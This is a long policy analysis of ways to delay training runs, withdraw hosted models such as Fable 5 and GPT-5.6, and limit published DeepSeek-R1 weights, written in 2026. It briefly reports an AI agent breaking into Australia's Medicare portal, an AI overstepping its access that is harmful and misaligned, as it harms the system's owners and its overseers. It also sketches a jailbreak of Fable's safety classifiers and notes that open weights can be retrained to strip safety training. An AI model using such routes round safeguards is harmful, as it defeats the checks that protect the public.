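### Before a run starts or in the middle

Suppose a developer plans a 145-day run on those 100,000 chips, at a total cost of $870 million. If it postpones the start, it can find other work for the chips in advance and may lose very little. If it pauses for six weeks on day 100 without warning, it may lose up to $252 million in idle time, but it keeps the first $600 million of training. If it abandons the model on day 100, it loses that $600 million, apart from what its researchers have learned. An outside party that wants to prevent a run therefore has a much better chance before the run starts.

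By day 100, however, there is a partly trained model to test. Officials know less before the run starts, but enough to make some decisions. Anthropic decided that it should protect the weights better without needing to know what its next model could do. Poor security is an especially good reason to delay the start, because no one can steal weights that don't exist yet.

### How long voluntary promises last

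In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. By June it had made a weaker pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept." When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late October, Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run.

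Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and then delayed a run, so the promise would have been a poor guide to what the company did in 2026. This kind of promise is easy to keep while models are weak, and a company has the strongest reason to drop it when capable models make it hard to keep.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why even a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company believes that advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if it gets there first, but only 60 percent if a rival does. If it stops and the rival doesn't, it has made things worse by its own estimate. Every leading developer can trust itself more than its rivals and reach the same conclusion.

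Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants Congress to pass a law.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

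Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could extend the wait. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped design its successor. It would also prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human involvement.

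Under the rule, engineers could keep using the previous model to write code, so a company would lose only the extra help that the new model could have given it during the wait. These losses could still add up if a company develops models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 48 days apart. If it finished training major models at that pace, each would still be in its waiting period when the next one was ready.

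Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. By his estimates, even the 14-day wait would cause more delay than postponing one pretraining run.

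Enforcement would be awkward because safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research. Some projects plausibly improve both safety and capability, such as a better method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning. An outside evaluator could question Anthropic's classification but would need authority to overrule it.

### Limits based on prediction

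OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

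log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Lower scores are better. A score of 0.69 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half. The scores below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The percentages follow from the formula if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
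|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 (an upgraded model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop when it reaches an agreed limit. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit also accounts for better training methods. Pachocki suggested that before going further, developers might have to invent a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman backed the proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

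thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although post-training had made its models far more capable. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki wants other measurements as well, which would help if they covered what models can do after post-training.

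Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each divides text into tokens differently. Measuring errors per character on a shared set of texts would partly solve this, but companies would have to keep those texts out of their training data, or the scores would look better than they should.

Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki said OpenAI had not found this obvious in advance. This uncertainty makes any particular limit somewhat arbitrary, but it is also a reason to stop and test before the score goes much lower.

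### Whether an agency or a court should decide

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block, through a well-defined administrative process, releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He is open to limiting the compute that companies spend on AI research, but Johnson reports he prefers blocking models that become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. He argues that this rewards companies for improving safety. Lifland prefers compute limits, partly because nobody can yet measure risk well enough to avoid disputes over which models are safe. He still thinks the government should have the power to block, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own projects.

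In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

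Officials would find it very hard to meet that standard before a run starts, because they would have to prove that a model nobody has trained is about to cause a catastrophe. The process could also take too long. The NAACP had waited seven months for a ruling on its request to stop xAI's turbines, and a 145-day run would finish in less than five months. A court could act faster if the law set a deadline, and a court would also protect developers from officials who misuse the power. But under this standard, the government could probably intervene only late in a run or after an incident.

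### Incumbents, China and antitrust law

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers would let the biggest companies write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The danger is real if the law requires expensive paperwork, because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford lawyers more easily than a new competitor. A waiting period is a weaker example because it affects a company only when it trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and it gives smaller rivals time to catch up. Amodei also opposes using federal law to cancel most state rules or weaken companies' liability for harm, which makes the proposal look less like a way to protect incumbents.

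Chinese competition is a more serious objection. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A waiting period that delayed the automation of AI research by two months would use up a sixth to a third of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei replies that the United States has time for some caution and can protect its lead by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of models. This seems reasonable for a delay of a few months. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, longer than any plausible lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

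According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Xi Jinping initially responded to Amodei's September proposal by calling it a "Cold War playbook," and Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of an agreement to limit training, but such an agreement would need a similar channel.

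Antitrust law is mainly a problem for voluntary limits. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety. Pachocki's common limits could run into this problem. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A mandatory waiting period would largely avoid the issue, because companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. A company can also delay a run on its own, as Anthropic did.

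Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. The xAI case suggests this is a fair worry. The federal government tried to end a lawsuit over unpermitted turbines because the Pentagon relied on Grok. Under a law like the one Amodei wants, the same government might have to decide whether Grok's next training run was too dangerous. It could be lenient with a company it depended on and harsh with one that had criticized it.

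One way to limit abuse would be to let an agency order a short hold that expired unless a court extended it. If the agency stopped a 100,000-chip run for 30 days and turned out to be wrong, the idle chips would cost the developer at most about $180 million. The agency would have 30 days to present its evidence, and the developer could resume from its last checkpoint if the court did not extend the hold.

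## Limiting and withdrawing a hosted model: Mythos, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

In 2026, no American agency clearly had the power to stop a training run, but on June 12 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer in the world. This took one evening because Anthropic hosted both models and could switch off access. That spring and summer, the White House also limited access to two other models just by asking.

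### The wider preview of Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities without human help. The company considered it too useful to hackers for a public release, so it shared the model with the US government and a few dozen security and technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organizations, for a total of roughly 120. At the end of the month, an administration official said the White House opposed the expansion because of security concerns and limited compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

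Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing the additional organizations with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It seems to have held off on adding them during those talks, although no law required it to. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that the company had only recently begun to repair its relations with the administration after a dispute over military use of its models. Anthropic had itself chosen to restrict Mythos, so the two sides disagreed only about how many users could safely have access.

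The restriction also delayed defensive security work, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The 70 organizations had to wait to use the model to look for flaws in their own software.

### The June 2 order

The administration began by removing Biden-era rules on safety reviews, Semafor points out, but by May it was preparing an executive order on reviewing new models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration abruptly postponed the order late that month, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Officials had been fighting over how strict and how mandatory the reviews should be. President Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

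The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

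Section 3(c) bars officials from reading these provisions as authority to require a license, clearance or permit. But the order preserves all the powers that agencies have under existing law, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5's first three days

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners and offered Fable 5 to the public. Fable's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually still reach only harmless material.

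American and British government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official who spoke to Axios, the administration had nevertheless tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

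Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

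Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans lost access even though the directive didn't apply to them. Transformer argues that officials expected this and used export law to block the model altogether.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed about 100 American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. Fable 5 had been available for three days before customers lost access for almost three weeks.

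### Twenty companies for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Fable was offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

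On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request, and Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model." The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then set the public release for July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

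Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted," and the June order did not in fact create an approval requirement. But about a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A developer that read both statements might reasonably conclude that it needed approval in practice.

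### Export law and access to a model

| Government action | Date in 2026 | Legal basis | Likely result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing wider access to Mythos Preview | Late April | No public legal basis; a request | Worse relations with the administration |
| Offering review before release | From June 2 | Executive order; voluntary | No direct penalty |
| Restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to 30 | Export control law | A violation of federal law |
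| Limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | No public legal basis; a request | Possibly a directive like Anthropic's |

Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. Sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter," which imposes a license requirement on a single company. It did not publish the letter or ask for public comments first.

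The department cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep sensitive items away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

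The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also never treated access to a hosted model, whose weights stay on the server, as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the source code or technology. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors doubt it already has this authority. The regulation on military intelligence is also tied to specific countries, but the directive covered all foreigners.

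Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the computation or the capability. The government's best answer may be that the export is the model's output. If Fable writes working attack code for someone abroad, that person has received technical information with an obvious military use. This argument could justify controls on some of Fable's answers, but it is hard to extend to answers that help a foreigner with a spreadsheet.

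Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Because the department has lifted the controls, the court may never decide whether they were legal.

A Commerce rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license for chips in data centers that provide significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule controls chips, which are goods, so it doesn't settle whether access to a model is an export. But it is public and names the countries it covers. In June, a critic quoted in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) complained that Canadians could not use American models while loopholes let the chips behind them go to China. The rule may reduce that problem.

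### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic said on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. As the company understood it, the technique mainly involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one.

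Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

If these results are right, the directive denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Hoefer adds that at least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work considered it defensive research and disputed the word "jailbreak."

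Officials had reason to worry about more than this one technique, because on the afternoon of June 12 nobody could be sure that Amazon had found the only gap in Fable's safeguards. Fable is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a serious gap in them could have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

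An official gave Axios another reason, according to Transformer: the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. This argument does not depend on the jailbreak. It also fits the dates fairly well, though that may be a coincidence. The June 2 order had given agencies until July 2 to prioritize defending their computer systems, and the controls ended on June 30. Hoefer also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

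Transformer agrees that the government should be able to keep dangerous models off the market, but it calls this decision arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. It adds that the administration's feud with Anthropic makes it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, but said this directive had not come from a transparent process based on technical facts. It warned that the standard applied to Fable would stop essentially every new frontier release. That is probably true if, as Anthropic believes, no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

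A more workable standard would consider how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on that addition, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A government agency would need to check the scores, since the developer has a reason to keep them low.

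### Why Anthropic and OpenAI complied

Anthropic had 90 minutes to act on a legal order, and willful violations of export law can be crimes. A lawsuit would probably have lasted longer than the controls did. Anthropic's separate challenge that year to its designation by the government as a supply-chain risk took more than six months to reach a ruling on appeal. The company could also expect negotiation to be quicker, because it thought officials had misunderstood the evidence and it could show them its tests.

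OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5. Suppose each day of general availability was worth the same amount to OpenAI. Waiting delayed general availability by 13 days, while refusing risked a withdrawal like Fable 5's, which lasted 19 days. On those figures, OpenAI should have waited only if it thought a withdrawal was at least 68 percent likely. But withdrawing a model soon after launch also damages customers' trust in the developer. If OpenAI considered that damage as bad as losing another 20 days of availability, a 33 percent chance of withdrawal would have been enough to justify waiting.

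Fear of a directive was probably not the only reason. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Without the government's request, OpenAI would probably have released the model broadly around June 26, so the intervention delayed general access by about two weeks.

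### Acting before or after release

| | GPT-5.6, before general release | Fable 5, after release |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly the limit took effect | From the first day of the preview | The same evening |
| Who was affected | Customers who had to wait | Customers who were already using the model |
| How long it lasted | 13 days | 19 days |
| Evidence available | Previews and tests | Tests, three days of public use and Amazon's report |
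| The developer's position | Could legally refuse | Needed a license or a change of policy |

Limiting a model before release is much easier on customers, because nobody has built anything on it yet. After release, a business may have connected Fable to its coding tools, sales software or internal agents. Some of these systems switch to a developer's latest model automatically, so a company might not know that it depends on Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find every connection and work out which of their foreign employees could reach the models, directly or indirectly.

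The disruption could have been far worse, but Fable was only three days old and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's revenue averaged roughly $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the withdrawal cost it 5 percent of that, it lost about $120 million over 19 days. A model that hospitals, banks or the military had used for a year would be much harder to withdraw, even if the legal power were the same. A government can itself become one of the customers who object, as the Pentagon did when it defended the power supply for xAI's Grok.

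Release provides evidence that earlier testing can't. Several teams had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, yet the government acted on a report it received within three days of the launch. A preview for 20 companies provides some of this evidence at less risk, but approved partners who want to keep their access may try less hard to break the safeguards than hackers would. An agency that can act only before release would have to decide with incomplete information and couldn't correct its mistakes afterward.

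The government's bargaining position was stronger after release. Anthropic had already paid to train the model and could now gain only the revenue from selling access. It couldn't take that business to another country, because the directive covered foreigners everywhere. The Commerce Department was therefore much like the party that controls the permit in the obsolescing bargain, which can ask for more once the developer has spent its money.

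The department was under some pressure too. While Fable was offline, American companies went without a product that their government had not barred them from using. Anthropic still had the weights, so either side could end the dispute quickly. Access began to return the day after the controls ended. The European Commission could also order a withdrawal, but only from the European market.

### What the government obtained

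By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had made one change to Fable and four commitments about its future work with the government:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.
- It promised selected government partners more early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. Its technical staff will help with the tests.
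- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- It will work with the government and competitors toward a shared, voluntary safety standard.

Anthropic doesn't say it made these commitments in exchange for lifting the controls, and some of them extend nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The company would probably have offered some of them under the June 2 order anyway. They are also fairly vague, with no public penalty or end date. Still, early access is valuable to a government that had just failed to persuade Anthropic to hold a release. Officials who have studied the next model for several weeks can raise objections before any customer depends on it.

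The controls had no direct effect on training. Anthropic kept the weights and could still train Fable's successors, and its American employees could presumably go on using both models. The directive shut out its foreign employees until an exemption on June 26 that covered only Mythos 5. This may have slowed some research, but there is no public account of how much.

Controls on customers' access don't prevent harm that a model causes before its release. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal on June 18, six days after the directive. The US government was restricting access to a released model with strong safeguards while an experimental one had access to the live internet.

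### The Pentagon as a customer

Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had tried to use its leverage as a large customer to change Anthropic's terms. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract but would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded "all lawful use," and when Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk in March, which let the department exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defense work. The designation rested on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California set aside the part based on a law about sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk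 Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other part by 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified, even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now use the law against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The whole contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the Pentagon had little leverage as a buyer. Its power to keep Claude out of other companies' defense work is a larger threat, but by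 November Anthropic had not publicly given up either restriction.

### The search for a regular procedure

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework required by the June order. It did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or the date companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

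Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Large companies had read it, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. There is a case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. That doesn't justify withholding the deadlines, the names of the responsible officials or any appeal process, which a small developer would need to know to plan a release.

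On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. It calls for internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

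The accord covers training, which the June controls did not, and it now has some deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They aim to have their board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these steps determines when the government may delay or withdraw a model, or what evidence it needs to do so.

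The government's main testing center, CAISI, is also in a weak position to run a regular procedure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. The administration has since renamed it CAISSI to include the word "superintelligence." According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

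As of early December 2026, the decisions therefore still appear to be made case by case. The Commerce Department could send another developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and no court has ruled on whether that letter was legal. Hoefer warns that such decisions can add up to a set of rules before anyone deliberately writes them. OpenAI's limited preview, two weeks after the directive, may have been an early example of this.

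## Published weights: DeepSeek-R1 and the limits of a ban

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it still controlled the weights. Nobody has such control over DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published on Hugging Face on January 20, 2025. The MIT License lets anyone copy, change and sell them, and DeepSeek encouraged users in its release note to "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also published six smaller models trained on R1's output.

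DeepSeek also offered R1 through a website and a phone app. Most of the official action against the company in 2025 concerned this hosted service.

### Italy, South Korea and government devices

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on January 28, 2025. The company replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, that EU privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On January 30, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through its service, citing an inadequate privacy policy and the storage of users' data in China, among other problems (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). The Garante also noted that registered users could still log in through the website that day. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis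 and Raj, 2026).

The order did not cover the weights, so an Italian company could still download R1 and run it on its own servers without sending any data to China. This was consistent with the Garante's aim, which was to protect users' data rather than to ban the model.

South Korea delayed new downloads of DeepSeek's app and attached conditions. DeepSeek admitted it had not considered Korean privacy law and removed the app from Korean stores on February 15. People who already had the app could keep using it, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Over the next two months, DeepSeek added age checks, let users keep their prompts out of training, and stopped sending new prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Downloads resumed on April 28, before officials had verified whether the subsidiary had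 deleted the prompts it had already received, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated more readily in South Korea partly because the regulator there had a record of tough enforcement. In an earlier case, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. A similar order against DeepSeek would have destroyed the company's copy of R1 but not the copies held by others.

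Many governments also banned DeepSeek from their own devices. The US Navy, NASA, several American states and Australia did so in early 2025, and Taiwan had barred Chinese AI from all government agencies by that November, according to ANI's *Chinese CCP-influenced AI sparks outrage as Taiwan imposes government-wide ban* (2025). A government can enforce such a ban because it manages the devices and employs the people who use them. The University of Idaho, following US Energy Department requirements, extended its ban to downloaded weights on devices owned by the Energy Department.

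An agency that runs DeepSeek's model on its own server keeps its data there, but the model is still vulnerable to malicious instructions, which is a reason for a ban to cover downloaded weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in tests by CAISI, a US government center, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models.

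### How R1 spread

Microsoft began offering R1 through its Azure cloud service and GitHub on January 29, the day before Italy's order, as it announced in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). It added a content filter that customers could turn off. Christakis and Raj report that Microsoft barred its employees from DeepSeek's platform, so it evidently saw the platform and the model as separate risks. The chipmaker Nvidia also offered R1.

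Other companies published altered versions of R1. Unsloth AI released *DeepSeek-R1-BF16*, a copy in a different number format. Perplexity, an American search company, released *R1 1776*, which it retrained to remove Chinese government censorship.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Christakis and Raj conclude that the regulators had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's global growth. But the download figure covers all of DeepSeek's models, and it doesn't show how many people used them or what would have happened without the bans.

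Estimates of DeepSeek's market share are more informative. Microsoft researchers put it at 89 percent in China, 43 percent in Russia and 11 to 18 percent in parts of Africa, while it stayed low in North America and Europe. The bans may have contributed to the low Western share, but competition presumably did too, since ChatGPT is widely used in the West but not officially available in China or Russia.

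### Why publication cannot be undone

If China had ordered DeepSeek to withdraw R1 ten days after its release, DeepSeek could have deleted its files from Hugging Face within minutes, but Microsoft and an unknown number of other people already had copies. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. Anyone with a copy can pass it on, and the license permits this.

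The authorities would then have to find the copies. A hosting site can recognize an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a search for the original files' hashes would miss both Unsloth's version and Perplexity's. A site could compare the weights instead, but the more someone retrains a model, the harder it is to tell whether it is still R1. DeepSeek trained the six smaller models on R1's answers, and they contain none of its weights.

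Private use is even harder to detect. Someone who runs R1 on their own computers has no account for DeepSeek to close and sends the company no prompts to check. They can also retrain the model to ignore its safety training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's paper on the model, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that further training could compromise a public model's safety protections.

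A withdrawal would still inconvenience people who hadn't yet downloaded the model or who wanted a copy from a trusted source. That might matter in the first hours after a release, before many people have copies.

### What outside parties can still do

| Point of control | What it can achieve | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove the files and known derivatives | Anyone with a copy or access to another site |
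| Cloud companies | Refuse to offer the model, filter its output, close accounts | Anyone with their own chips or a less careful provider |
| Chip supply | Limit how many copies people can run | Users who need only a few chips |
| Business users' liability | Make companies avoid the model or add safeguards | Criminals and foreign governments |
| The developer's next model | Prevent or change a future release | Nobody, unless the weights leak |

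Most of these controls work best on people with something to lose. A bank has auditors and a reputation, so it will probably obey a ban on a particular model. A company in the EU that runs R1 on its own servers is responsible for the personal data it enters. A hacker is unlikely to worry about a ban or about responsibility for personal data.

Regulators can also ask other companies for help. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and urged them to consider blocking it in Germany, according to Christakis and Raj. Blocking the app could make it harder to get, but Apple and Google can't control model weights on other people's servers.

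The developer's next model is the most promising target because the weights are still in one place. However, a law that relies on training compute could easily miss a model like R1. R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

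That is a third of the EU's threshold for notice and about a thirtieth of California's. Later training added to the total, but DeepSeek would have had to triple it to reach even the EU's threshold.

### Whether the hardware is a practical limit

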